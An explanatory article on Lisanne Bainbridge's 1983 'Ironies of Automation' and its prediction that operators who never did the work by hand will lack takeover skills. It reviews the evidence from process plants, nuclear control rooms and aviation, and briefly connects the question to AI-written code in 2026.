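# The ironies of automation and professionals who never did the work by hand

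## What did the 1983 "ironies of automation" paper argue?

Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can worsen the problems with human operators that engineers meant it to remove. The paper has become one of the most influential works on how people and automated systems work together. When a machine takes over the routine work, people still have to monitor it and take over when it fails. Both tasks require skills that people used to practice through the routine work. In a single sentence, Bainbridge also worried that later operators would never have controlled a plant by hand, unlike the people who monitored automated plants in her day.

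Bainbridge was a British cognitive psychologist at University College London. Since the 1960s she had studied how operators think while controlling a changing process, such as the electricity supply to steel-making furnaces. She presented the paper in September 1982 at a conference on man-machine systems in Baden-Baden, West Germany, and the control-engineering journal *Automatica* published a revised version in 1983. She wrote mainly about process industries, such as power generation and chemicals, where operators keep temperatures, pressures and flows on target from a control room. Few of these plants were fully automated. Typically, machinery handled normal running and shut-down, while people handled start-up and anything abnormal. She also took examples from the flight deck.

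In the 2017 retrospective *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, Barry Strauch, an accident investigator from the US National Transportation Safety Board, places the paper in the aftermath of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Investigators had found operator errors among the causes, and managers, designers and regulators called for taking operators out of such systems altogether. Strauch counts Bainbridge among the researchers who explained why this would make matters worse.

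### The work that automation leaves to people

Bainbridge began with designers, who may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient and so try to eliminate the operator from the system. But designers make errors too, and she held that these can be a major source of operating problems. She had no good numbers for this, and wrote that people who had collected such data were reluctant to publish them because the figures were hard to interpret. Designers also leave the operator every task they cannot think how to automate, whether or not those tasks add up to a job that a person can do well.

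The tasks left to people are monitoring, which means watching that the automatic system works correctly, and takeover, in which a person replaces the automation while the process is still running. Later writers on automation call a job that consists of monitoring with occasional takeover a supervisory role.

The paper's most quoted irony concerns operators taking over from the automation. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling. They then need to be "more rather than less skilled, and less rather than more loaded, than average", but the automation has removed the practice they would need for this.

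Bainbridge saw another irony in asking operators to monitor an automatic controller that was installed because it does the job better than they do. A computer can make decisions faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria, so nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should be trusted here, and Bainbridge called the task impossible. Laboratory studies of vigilance had also shown that even a motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can alert the operator to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms are broken. Some managers made operators write a log to keep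 them alert, but people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

Some of these difficulties would remain even for a fully practised operator, who would still be slower than the computer and lose concentration after half an hour. Other parts of monitoring depend on skill. In a batch process, where temperatures and pressures must follow a set course over time, the operator has to know what that course should look like. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which revisits Bainbridge's argument, says more generally that unskilled supervisors would not know what to look for and would be useless in a takeover.

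Bainbridge also thought the job was a bad one. She knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. This is a single anecdote, and she gave no details. She thought skill matters to people partly because it assures them that they could take over if they had to. Without that skill, she argued, the work is very boring but carries great responsibility, and operators have no chance to gain or keep the abilities they need to handle it.

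Bainbridge called it "perhaps the final irony" that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. Operators who handle frequent alarms get plenty of practice in controlling the process and thinking about it in their daily work, but a plant that almost never needs them gives them none. The expense is awkward for an owner who bought the automation to save on labour. Written procedures do not solve this problem, because they cannot cover every event. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence to fill the gaps.

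### The generational prediction

At the end of a paragraph on long-term knowledge, Bainbridge wrote that there was "some concern" that the automated systems of the day, monitored by former manual operators, were "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have".

Bainbridge did not say whose concern it was, and she cited no study or data to support it, although she did cite sources for other claims nearby, such as the half-hour limit on attention and the difference between experienced and inexperienced operators when they move a process to a new level. There was little to measure in 1982, because the first generation of operators was still in the control room. She deduced the prediction from a view of learning. Bainbridge held that people develop useful knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and seeing whether it works, and that people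 taught the same material in a classroom, without suitable practical exercises, will understand and remember little of it. If she was right, an operator who has never controlled the process will lack that knowledge, however long he has watched it.

The word "riding" also implies that a good early record is weak evidence about the later years. If an automated plant runs safely for its first fifteen years, part of the credit may belong to operators who learned the process by hand before the controllers arrived, and their contribution ends when they retire. An owner who concludes from the record that the plant no longer needs skilled people could be wrong, and nothing in the figures at that point would reveal the mistake.

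Bainbridge wrote that later operators "cannot be expected" to have the skills, which leaves room for an employer to teach them deliberately. She proposed regular manual control or simulator practice for that purpose. Where shutting a process down is simple and cheap, she recommended doing it automatically, so that nobody has to take over. The missing skills matter when a process cannot simply stop, as with an aircraft in the air.

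### Losing a skill and never building it

The paper describes both operators who once controlled the process well but lost the ability through disuse, and operators who never gained it. Medical educators now call the first problem deskilling and the second never-skilling (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025, *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*). They also describe mis-skilling, in which errors or bias in an AI system reinforce incorrect behaviour in its user. Bainbridge used the word "deskilled" herself, but mostly for jobs that had been reduced to monitoring, whose holders insisted on high pay as the last sign of their former status.

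Suppose two operators work the same shift at a chemical plant. The older one ran the plant by hand for ten years and has monitored an automatic controller for the past ten. The younger one was hired after the controller was installed. One night the controller fails, and neither can steady the temperature. The older operator has lost the fine timing of his corrections, but he still knows roughly how the plant responds, and a few days on a simulator may restore much of that timing. The younger operator never learned to run the plant by hand and needs the training that the older one received twenty years earlier.

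The two failures also require different evidence. A researcher can detect deskilling by testing the same person before and after a period of disuse. To detect never-skilling, the researcher has to compare people who trained with the automation against people who trained without it, because someone who never had the skill has no earlier performance to measure against. The two groups may differ in age, schooling, how they were selected and other ways. Evidence that practised people lose skill through disuse therefore does not establish the generational prediction, which is a claim about never-skilling.

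Working automation can hide a missing skill for a long time. OnlineMedEd, a medical-education company, reports that a 2026 framework in the journal *Nature Medicine* warns of "false proficiency", competence that looks real until someone takes the AI away. Strauch describes an earlier example from aviation, a turboprop airliner that crashed on approach to Columbus, Ohio, in 1994. The captain had failed two qualifying examinations, having trouble with instrument approaches both times, and passed each on the second attempt. A first officer who had flown with him said the captain usually left such approaches to the autopilot. On the last flight the autopilot held the path correctly, but the captain had to manage the airspeed himself, without outside visual cues, and he let it fall until the aircraft stalled. In Strauch's reading, the automation had hidden an existing weakness.

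Towards the end of the paper, Bainbridge came close to the same idea when she discussed computer displays, which were improving. She wondered how much an operator would learn about a process if the screen presented it so well that he did not have to think, though she marked this as speculation. She also remarked that an operator who follows a computer's advice gets no practice in being "intelligent". These remarks are perhaps the paper's closest to present worries about AI assistants.

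### Reception

Strauch reports that by early November 2016, Google Scholar listed 1,800 works that cited the paper, compared with 564 that cited a 1980 article by Wiener and Curry on flight-deck automation, which had raised several of the same problems. He suggests that Bainbridge's wider scope and brevity helped, and that readers were more receptive by 1983. He also describes the paper as an extension of the work of Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who classified operators' behaviour by skills, rules and knowledge. Bainbridge has flatly denied this. She had spent much of her career criticising Rasmussen's models, which she thought left out how an operator builds up an overview of a changing situation by working on it.

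Reviewers have mostly concluded that the ironies persist. Baxter, Rooksby, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, reviewed published cases from three fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the original problems remained. Cloud computing had added a new problem, because computing power was now so cheap that developers could bypass company procedures, sometimes producing less dependable systems. They acknowledged that published cases cannot show how widespread these problems are.

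Strauch matched the ironies to accidents, some of which he had helped to investigate. In one, the second mate of a cruise ship saw the vessel turning strangely under its automatic navigation system and took the helm, as operators learn to do. His steering made the swings larger, the ship heeled to 24 degrees, and 298 people were injured. This closely matches Bainbridge's warning that an operator who takes over might set the process into oscillation. But lost skill explains at most part of the accident, because two senior officers had also given the system unsuitable settings and left the bridge, and the mate did not know what they had entered.

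Accidents chosen because they fit a theory cannot show how often it holds, and they leave out the accidents that automation prevented. Strauch himself reported that the United States commonly had two or three major air transport accidents a year around 1983, whereas its most recent fatal airliner crash when he wrote was in 2013. He judged that the ironies were unresolved but the systems were safer. Both can be true, because automation can make emergencies rarer and still leave people badly placed to deal with the ones that remain. His cases provide little evidence about the generational prediction, however, because the flight crews had probably all flown by hand at some stage. He noted that commercial pilots typically learn on simple aircraft without automation.

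Most research on the ironies has dealt with fields where human safety is the overriding concern and there is little time to recover from a problem, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Are We Automating Ourselves Into a Corner*. Office work drew much less attention while people still did most of it themselves.

### Why the question is live in 2026

In parts of the software industry, engineers no longer write most of the code themselves. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it was merging into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure is self-reported, and it doesn't measure the reviewers' skill. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that engineers now direct and review work they used to type. Most of them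 presumably learned the trade by writing code, much as Bainbridge's first supervisors had learned theirs by running the plant, but a graduate who joins such a team in 2026 may start by reviewing.

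## Why would someone who has only supervised be unable to take over?

To take over, a person who has only supervised would need the three things Bainbridge listed: the manual skill to steer the process, long-term knowledge of how it behaves, and working storage, her term for the operator's current picture of what the process is doing. In *Processes underlying human performance*, Bainbridge (1998) described skilled behaviour as behaviour that wastes no movement or thought and that people adapt to the circumstances, so her use of "skill" covers thinking as much as dexterity.

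### Control skill

Operators often have to change the level of a process, for example by raising a temperature ten degrees. According to studies that Bainbridge cited, an experienced operator does this in as few actions as possible and the process moves smoothly to its new level, while under an inexperienced operator it swings back and forth around the target.

The operator has to get the gain and the timing right. Gain is how much he corrects for an error of a given size. Timing is hard because many processes respond late. Bainbridge (1974), in *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task*, mentioned a paper mill where a change to the first stages of paper-making showed up in the finished product four minutes later and 50 yards away.

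A small model shows how a delay can turn a sensible correction into an oscillation. Suppose that the output of a process stands at 0 and the operator wants it at 10. He sees the output one step late, and at each step he corrects a fixed share, k, of the error he sees:

new output = current output + k × (10 − output one step earlier)

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
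| k = 1 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| k = 0.25 | 2.5 | 5 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 8.9 | 9.4 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| One correct move, then wait | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With k = 1 the operator corrects the whole error he sees. Without the delay, his first move would take the output to the target of 10 and he would stop. With the delay, the display still reads 0 after that move, so he adds another 10 and the output reaches 20. Later he sees 20 for two steps and subtracts 10 each time, which takes the output back to 0. The swings never die out, and with k above 1 they grow. A cautious operator with k = 0.25 avoids overshooting but is still short of the target after eight steps. The expert knows that a move of 10 raises the output by 10 and that the display lags, so he makes the move once and waits. The model is only an illustration, because no real operator follows a fixed formula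 and real plants have many interacting variables.

Control engineers call the expert's move open-loop control, which means acting without waiting for feedback. It works only if the operator knows how much effect each move has. Attwood's *The interaction between human and automatic control* describes how a machineman in a paper mill did this in the 1960s. When the schedule changed to heavier or lighter paper, he decided how far to move the gate that feeds pulp to the machine, using a rough table of settings he carried in his head.

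People have to develop this ability. In *Analysis of Human Skill Development in Manual Ramp-Tracking Tasks*, Willems, Pool and colleagues (2019) studied how people do so as they learn to follow a moving target. They used a scheme with three successive stages. In compensatory control, people only react to the error. In pursuit control, they also respond to the target's own movement. In precognitive control, they produce a response they have already learned.

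An operator who takes over without this skill has to wait for feedback after every move and will find it hard to interpret. If the output climbs to 20, a valve may have stuck open, or he may have pushed too hard. Bainbridge pointed out that the operator also has to undo the effects of his own poor control, which adds to his workload when he is already dealing with a fault.

### Knowledge of the process

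The expert's single move works only while the process responds as usual, and something has often changed by the time a person has to take over. The operator then needs a new strategy. Bainbridge held that operators work one out from what they know about how the process could behave.

An operator who once knew how to control the process may fail to recall that knowledge, because recall depends on how often a person uses what they know. Bainbridge compared it to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and has not thought about since. She held that this knowledge comes only with use, so an operator who has never controlled the process may not have it at all. Students who learn the theory without practical exercises have no framework to make it meaningful, and they do not learn to recall it when they need it during the task.

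One study of pilots gives slight support to the idea that knowing the theory is not enough to take over. Hollister and colleagues tested private and commercial pilots on three flights in 1973. The pilots' scores on written quizzes had no effect on how well they flew, according to *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on skill retention. But all of these pilots had learned by flying, so the result does not show how a beginner who knew only the theory would have done.

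Bainbridge's study of a steelworks shows more clearly what operators learn. A power controller there shared out electricity among five furnaces. The works had a fixed allowance for each half-hour and paid heavy penalties for exceeding it, but cutting the supply to a furnace at the wrong stage could spoil the steel. Experienced operators and university students ran a computer simulation of the job while thinking aloud. At first, beginners simply cut the power when the meters showed that the works was using too much. Experienced operators first checked whether a furnace was about to finish a stage that used a lot of electricity, since the drop in demand might make a cut unnecessary. Beginners learned only slowly to take such events into account.

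However, Bainbridge found little difference between the two groups when she measured how they controlled the furnaces. They made only nine or ten control actions an hour, which gave her little to compare. The differences appeared in what people said as they worked. The study therefore supports the idea that experienced operators think differently more than the idea that they get better results. On a slow process, a beginner may do reasonably well as long as nothing unusual happens.

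### Working storage

Working storage is about the present state of the process, so even an expert has to build it afresh each time he starts work. Bainbridge wrote that it contains the results of the operator's predictions and decisions, including what he plans to do next, rather than meter readings. In the steelworks, operators kept track of the next important change in a furnace and the best action to take if one was needed. They often relied on this stored picture instead of reading the panel again. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.

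*Processes underlying human performance* describes the build-up as a cycle in which the operator's thinking creates an overview, the overview determines what he thinks about or does next, and the result updates the overview. If this is right, someone could watch a screen for hours and build up very little. Bainbridge gave a possible example from air traffic control, where controllers wrote details of each flight on paper strips. Printing the strips would save effort, but if controllers use the writing time to work out how each flight fits into the whole situation, they would also lose that time.

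A supervisor who has to act quickly must therefore act on very little information, whether or not they ever ran the plant by hand. But building a picture of the plant's current state is partly a learned skill. Beginners in the steelworks study had trouble using what they found out in one part of the task when they moved to another. They also reviewed the furnaces in alphabetical order, whereas experienced operators grouped those at the same stage. An operator with an out-of-date picture may also go ahead with a planned change after other events have made it unnecessary.

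### The prediction as an argument

Bainbridge did not set out the steps behind the generational prediction. A reconstruction might look like this:

1. To take over a running process, a person needs control skill and knowledge of how the process behaves.
2. People acquire that skill and knowledge only by acting on the process and seeing the results. (Never learning)
3. Supervising a reliable automated process gives people few chances to act on it. (Both forgetting and never learning)
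4. Skill and knowledge fade when people do not use them. (Forgetting)
5. The first supervisors did the work by hand before automation arrived.
6. Later supervisors start after automation, and nobody gives them equivalent practice elsewhere. (Never learning)

Conclusion: employers cannot expect later supervisors to have the takeover skills that the first ones brought to the job.

If skills never faded, the first supervisors would stay competent until they retired, but their successors would still lack the skills that come from doing the work by hand. Forgetting narrows the gap between the generations, because older operators who forget enough may perform as badly as younger ones. Working storage is not in the list because supervisors of either generation can lack a good picture of the current state of the process.

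Macroresilience's *Deskilling and The Cul-de-Sac of Near Perfect Automation*, a blog essay that makes much the same prediction, adds that the change is hard to reverse. If an owner brings back the older, less automated equipment, the second generation will never have used it, so more automation always looks like the better option. Without offering data on either group, the essay suggests that derivatives traders who spent their careers on simple models can usually sense when a complex pricing system is malfunctioning, and raises the question of how a novice who has known only the complex system would manage.

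Employers can make the sixth premise false by arranging practice. The second premise, a claim about how people learn, is the weakest part of the argument.

### Relearning compared with first learning

A lapsed expert and a person who never learned the work might perform equally badly when the automation fails, but still differ in how fast they could become competent. Psychologists measure this difference as savings, which is how much less practice a person needs to regain a level of skill than to reach it the first time, and which can be large even if the person fails a test of the skill.

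Relearning a skill can take much less practice than learning it the first time. Gawron reports that a 1972 literature review by Gardlin and Sitterley found that people typically regained their final training level in fewer than half the original number of trials. In a 1971 study by Seltzer and McBrayer, commercial pilots regained proficiency after 25 minutes of instruction on the ground and an hour and a half in the air, while private pilots needed 50 minutes on the ground and two and a half hours in the air. Both groups needed much less training than a beginner does.

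Several reviews from the 1970s concluded that the best predictor of performance after a break is how well the person had learned the task before it. In Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer's 1960 experiment on instrument flying, people who had ten training trials consistently did better after 120 days than people who had five. But Ammons and colleagues found in 1958 that students who had practised a tracking task for eight hours were no better after two years than students who had practised for one. Eight hours is far less practice than a decade of running a plant, so that result may not apply to experienced operators.

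Some skills also seem to fade faster than others. Sitterley and Berge had people practise controlling a simulated space vehicle. Their continuous control declined only moderately during the first three months without practice, but their performance of procedures had deteriorated badly after one month. In a 1976 review, Prophet disputed that the two kinds of task differ fundamentally once researchers allow for how well organised the task is. If the difference is real, a lapsed operator might steer the process reasonably well but forget the steps of an emergency procedure.

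Savings in relearning help only when there is time to practice. An employer can easily give a lapsed pilot an hour and a half of flying before he returns to work, but an operator whose temperatures are already rising has no time for a refresher. People in the space-vehicle study improved after one warm-up run and were proficient again after five, but a real emergency allows none. During the takeover, the lapsed expert's only advantage is the skill he has kept without practice. A fair comparison of the generations would therefore test people both before and after a refresher.

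A lapsed expert may also know what he is missing. He can remember how the plant responded when he was good at controlling it, and he may ask for practice or call for help early. A person who has never controlled the plant has no such memory, and may take years of quiet shifts as proof of his competence. There is little evidence for this difference, though it seems plausible. In the 1973 study, pilots' assessments of their own skill were unrelated to how well they flew, even though they all had first-hand experience. Remembering his former skill could equally make a lapsed expert overconfident.

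### Can a person learn to take over by supervising?

An attentive supervisor might get useful feedback without doing the work himself, by predicting what the process will do next and checking whether it does. He would also have more time to think than someone busy with the controls. Bainbridge cited a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots using the autopilot reported planning in more depth when the aircraft itself had an emergency. They reported planning in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with those conditions.

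But an observer can learn little from a well-controlled process. In the model above, good automation would hold the output at 10, so the supervisor would see 10 at every step and could not work out how long the delay is or how far a given move would shift the output. Bainbridge noted that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. The same compensation would hide much of the process's ordinary behaviour from a learner.

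In *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens tested what people learn from controlling and from monitoring. In their 1978 experiment, 18 male students either used a hand control to keep a cursor on a moving target or watched an autopilot do it. The experimenters occasionally changed how the cursor responded, to simulate a failure, and the students pressed a trigger when they noticed. After three days, one group switched from controlling to monitoring, another did the reverse, and a third kept monitoring for three more days.

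Students noticed failures faster and more accurately when they were controlling the cursor than when they were monitoring it. Those who had controlled first were also better at monitoring than students new to the task, whereas the group that monitored throughout gained nothing from its first three days. Students who had monitored first had some advantage on their first test day as controllers, but it disappeared by the second, and the overall difference was not statistically reliable. The monitors had seen about five failures in each two-and-a-half-minute trial and received feedback after every trial, so a lack of failures or feedback does not easily explain the result. In the journal version, *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, Kessel and Wickens (1982) added that monitors with manual experience relied on different cues from monitors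 without it.

This partly supports Bainbridge's premise. The experiment measured how well people noticed a failure, but a takeover also requires them to bring the process back under control. The task was quick and physical, and Kessel and Wickens thought the controllers benefited from the feel of the hand control, which matters much less when an operator adjusts a furnace ten times an hour. The experiment also lasted only a few days, so it cannot show what a supervisor might learn over several years.

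Supervisors who step in often are better placed to take over, as Bainbridge recognised in writing about plants with frequent alarms. In a comment on the Macroresilience essay, Steve Waldman asked whether a pilot in charge of 50 drones would have to intervene often enough to keep his skills. The essay's author thought this could work if the drones called for help when they needed it, though he doubted that one person could actively monitor so many. This arrangement would give a few people a lot of practice, but mainly in short interventions.

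People can learn on a simulator instead of the real plant. Shepherd (1992) held that a training simulator should reproduce the task but need not closely resemble the equipment. Bainbridge thought that even a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, although learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. But a trainee in a simulator still does the work by hand, so successful simulator training would not refute the claim that people must act to learn.

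A better test would randomly assign beginners to manual control, passive monitoring, or monitoring in which they regularly predict what will happen and find out whether they were right, so that differences in age or schooling wouldn't distort the comparison. After equal hours of practice over several months, everyone would have to take over during a fault that none of them had seen before. Researchers could measure control skill by how far the process overshoots and how long it takes to settle, and process knowledge by whether people find the cause of the fault. If the supervisors who made predictions did as well as the manual group on both measures, the premise would be false. If they matched the manual group only at finding the cause, the premise would hold only for control skill, and the generational prediction would matter mainly in jobs where a person has to steer something in real time.

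## What happened in process plants once the manual operators had retired?

Bainbridge made her prediction about process plants, and enough time has passed to test it there. Suppose a plant employs a constant number of operators, each stays for 30 years, and the same number leave and join every year. If manual work ends on a single day, a third of the staff will never have worked by hand ten years later, and after 30 years none of them will have.

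| Years since manual work ended | Staff who never worked by hand | Average manual experience across all staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 15 years |
| 10 | 33% | 6.7 years |
| 20 | 67% | 1.7 years |
| 30 | 100% | 0 years |

A plant loses manual experience faster than it loses the operators who have it, because those with the most manual years retire first. After t years of automation, a share of 1 − t/30 of the staff have worked by hand, for an average of (30 − t)/2 years each. Averaged over all staff, that is (30 − t)²/60 years per person. Ten years after automation, two thirds of the operators have worked by hand, but the plant has lost more than half of its manual experience.

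On these assumptions, a plant that automated in 1980 would have lost its last manual operator in 2010. By 2026, just over half of its staff would have joined after that date and never worked alongside one. Real plants did not fit this pattern exactly. Many of the plants Bainbridge described still left start-up to people, so manual work ended in stages. An owner who stopped hiring after automation would have kept a high share of former manual operators for longer. Still, anyone who ran a plant by hand in 1980 would need a career of at least 46 years to still work there in 2026.

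Overlap between the generations matters if older operators teach younger ones what they know. *Bridging the Knowledge Gap*, on public water utilities, describes how operators informally pass on the knowledge behind process-control decisions, and warns that many utilities have no system for capturing it before people retire. This is a reason to worry about the later generation, but it doesn't measure how well they perform.

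### Zuboff's paper mills

Shoshana Zuboff observed the change from manual to computer control as it happened and described it in her 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine*. Her sites included three paper mills, a pharmaceutical company, a bank and an insurance company, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*. In the mills, operators who had worked on the plant floor moved to control rooms, where they ran the process from screens.

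Zuboff called the old way of working action-centred. Operators judged the process by physical cues, such as the feel of the pulp, and they learned from each other by talking and working together. On a screen they had only numbers. According to a Los Angeles Times review (1988), she expected "intellective" work to take over, in which employees spend most of the day turning raw computer data into useful knowledge. An operator would have to work out from the figures what was happening in a tank he could no longer see or touch.

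This complicates the generational prediction. If operators now control the mill entirely through screens, a new recruit may not need to judge pulp by hand. But skill with the screens might depend on the older manual skill. Someone who spent years beside the machinery can connect a reading on the screen to something he has seen, whereas a recruit has to learn that connection another way or do without it. Lacking it would matter most when a sensor fails and the readings are wrong.

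The computers may also have given later operators something new to learn from. Zuboff coined the word "informating" for the way computers turn events and objects into information. A recruit could study a record of temperatures and flows that nobody on the old plant floor had.

Shoshana Zuboff's fieldwork could not establish how well recruits who had never done the work by hand would do. Her website describes her sites as workplaces that had recently moved from traditional to computer-based work, so most of the people she studied had presumably learned the job the old way. Bainbridge described automated systems as "riding on" the skills of that generation.

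### Novices on simulated plants

Beginners in experiments are closer to the later generation of operators, because they have never run a real plant by hand. In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) ran three experiments with 80 engineering students each. The students learned to start up a simulated waste-water plant by setting valves and heaters in the right order and at the right time. In the first experiment, the start-up was a fixed sequence of 13 steps. In the second, the last steps depended on the temperatures the plant reached, and in the third, the students had to carry out two procedures at once.

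Training took two hours and ended with four start-ups without a manual. A week later, three quarters of the students had a half-hour refresher. One group practised the start-up four times with the manual, and another did it once without help as a test. The third group rehearsed the procedure on a computer by putting its steps in order and finding mistakes in it, but did not run the plant. Two weeks after the training, everyone had to start the plant again without help. The table gives the average output in litres of purified gas.

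| Start-up procedure | No refresher: end of training | No refresher: two weeks later | Rehearsal without running the plant: two weeks later | One test run: two weeks later | Four practice runs: two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 337 | 83 | 113 | 135 | 207 |
| Depends on temperature | 396 | 19 | 1 | 160 | 106 |
| Two procedures at once | 490 | 44 | 157 | 159 | 294 |

Students without a refresher lost between three quarters and 95% of their output. These figures exaggerate the forgetting, because Frank and Kluge compared the best of four initial attempts with the first attempt at the retest, so some of the drop would appear even if nobody had forgotten anything. Comparing the groups at the retest avoids this problem, and there the students who had practised did better overall, most consistently in the number of mistakes. But the results varied a great deal, and in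 every group at least one person produced nothing. In the second experiment, the refreshers taken together did not reliably raise output.

Rehearsing the steps without running the plant helped somewhat in two of the experiments. It didn't help at all in the third, where the students had to choose their last steps according to the temperature and averaged less than one litre. These results are roughly what one would expect from Bainbridge's view of learning, although each group had only about 20 people.

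Frank and Kluge explain the forgetting with the psychologist Robert Bjork's theory that a learned skill stays in memory but becomes harder to retrieve as other memories compete with it. If so, a refresher restores access to the skill, which would help explain why relearning is usually quicker than learning for the first time.

Forgetting is not always this fast. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000), in *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, used a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Automatic controllers kept oxygen, pressure and three other variables in range, and participants had to monitor them and take over when something failed, which is very close to a supervisory role. The researchers trained 25 people extensively, and 17 of them returned after eight months without practice. Performance did not show the general decline the researchers had expected, though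 participants concentrated more on the main control task when faults were complex.

The longer training may explain the difference, and so may the task, if step-by-step procedures do fade sooner than continuous control. But Sauer and colleagues tested only 17 people, so they could easily have missed a moderate decline. They had also taught some participants fixed procedures and others how the parts of the system affect each other. The two groups controlled the system about equally well but went about it in considerably different ways.

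Together these experiments suggest that people who have never worked in a plant can learn to take over from automation, but may lose the ability within weeks if their training was short. The results support the prediction only where an employer trains people briefly and then leaves them to monitor. None of the participants had spent years supervising a plant, and nobody gave the same test to former manual operators.

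Some researchers have begun to work with people who will hold these jobs. In *What should I do now?*, Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025) tried a virtual-reality refresher on 24 trainee chemical technicians, who made fewer errors and responded faster in simulated emergencies. They note that the chemical industry has no standard for refresher training like those in aviation and shipping. Klostermann, Conein and colleagues add that little is known about what makes skills fade in highly automated workplaces, or which refreshers prevent it.

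### Nuclear control rooms

Nuclear operators now learn much of their job on simulators, under detailed rules. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operators' Licenses* requires applicants to pass a written examination and an operating test. During training they must also carry out at least five significant control actions that change the reactor's power or its reactivity, which determines whether the chain reaction speeds up or slows down.

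The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was slow to accept simulators for this. Before 1987 it held that simulator experience was not necessarily equivalent to operating a real plant (Federal Register, 2001). From 1987 it required applicants to perform the five control actions on the actual reactor. Since November 2001 they have been allowed to perform all five on a simulator that reproduces their own plant, including its most recent load of fuel. An operator can now meet the requirement without ever changing the power of a real reactor. The Commission justified the change by citing better simulators and 14 years of successful experience with them.

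Operators also have to keep practising after they qualify. To keep a licence active, a power-reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter, and one who falls short has to complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. Operators take an operating test every year. In the standard retraining programme, they practise start-ups, shut-downs, losses of coolant and losses of electrical power every year and, every two years, failures of an automatic control system that affects the reactor, though the Commission may approve a different programme. These rules give later operators the deliberate practice that Bainbridge recommended and that they would not get just from supervising the plant.

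Real emergencies are too rare to show much about how operators perform, so researchers use simulated ones. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) describes two studies, one with 14 crews and one with four, designed to check methods for predicting human error. In one simulated accident, the plant lost the water supply to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The crews' instructions were to start an emergency cooling method once the water level in two of the three generators fell below 12%. In the harder version, two of the gauges stuck slightly above 12% while the real level fell to zero, so a crew that followed the instructions exactly would never have started the emergency cooling.

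In all ten recorded runs, crews that had not started the emergency cooling before the generators ran dry did so within the next 25 minutes. But some operators in the studies followed procedures word for word even when this worked against goals they understood well. For example, they waited for conditions to get worse until they matched the written instruction. The researchers thought that operators did this to save mental effort under stress. Crews also differed widely in how they handled the same accident, and misunderstanding the situation seemed to have worse consequences than slips such as skipping a step.

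The researchers had made some of the accidents much harder than usual, and they warn against treating these problems as common in real plants. The behaviour does fit Bainbridge's warning about relying on written procedures. The researchers did not set out to compare crews with different backgrounds, so it is unclear whether operators with long manual experience would have distrusted the gauges sooner.

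### Comparing the two generations

None of these studies compares operators who started before automation with operators who started after it, so none tests the generational prediction directly. Park, Boring and colleagues (2022), in *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration*, compared professional operators with students on a simplified simulator, but professionals of any generation have more training and experience than students.

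A comparison within one plant would have been hard to interpret even in 1995, when half of the staff in the model above had worked by hand. Everyone who had done so had been at the plant for at least 15 years, and no one else had. If the former manual operators had been better at taking over from the automation, a researcher could not have told whether manual work or long service was the reason.

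Researchers could get around this by comparing plants that automated at different times. If one plant automated in 1980 and a similar one in 1990, a researcher in 1995 could test the people each had hired in 1985. All of them would have ten years' service, but those at the second plant would have spent the first five working by hand. Researchers could still do this with plants that automated in the past twenty years or so. In the nuclear industry, simulator records might supply some of the data. *Analyses Methods and Pilot Applications of SACADA Database*, by Azarm, Kim and colleagues, drew on 25,784 data points from licensed operators' exercises. The researcher would also need to know when and how each operator had learned the job.

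Accident reports cannot replace such a comparison. A thorough investigation can establish that an operator misread the process and trace his training, as investigators traced the captain's history after the Columbus crash. Several such cases in plants would show that never-skilling can contribute to accidents, but not how often it does, because investigators rarely write reports when an operator takes over and nothing goes wrong.

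Fewer accidents would not prove that later operators are as good as earlier ones. In a hypothetical plant, operators had to take over 20 times a year in 1985 and failed one time in 20, causing one accident a year. By 2015, better equipment has reduced the takeovers to two a year, but operators now fail one time in five. Accidents now happen only once every two and a half years, even though each takeover is four times as likely to cause one. The owner would have to count successful takeovers as well as accidents to detect the decline.

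## Do experienced airline pilots lose manual skill when automation flies?

Skill loss is easier to study in airline pilots than in plant operators, because pilots regularly return to simulators, where researchers can switch off the automation one system at a time. Most pilots in this section learned to fly by hand and then spent much of their careers supervising automation. They resemble Bainbridge's first generation, so anything they have lost is deskilling. They seem to handle the aircraft fairly well but have more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. However, none of the researchers tested the same pilots before and after years of supervising.

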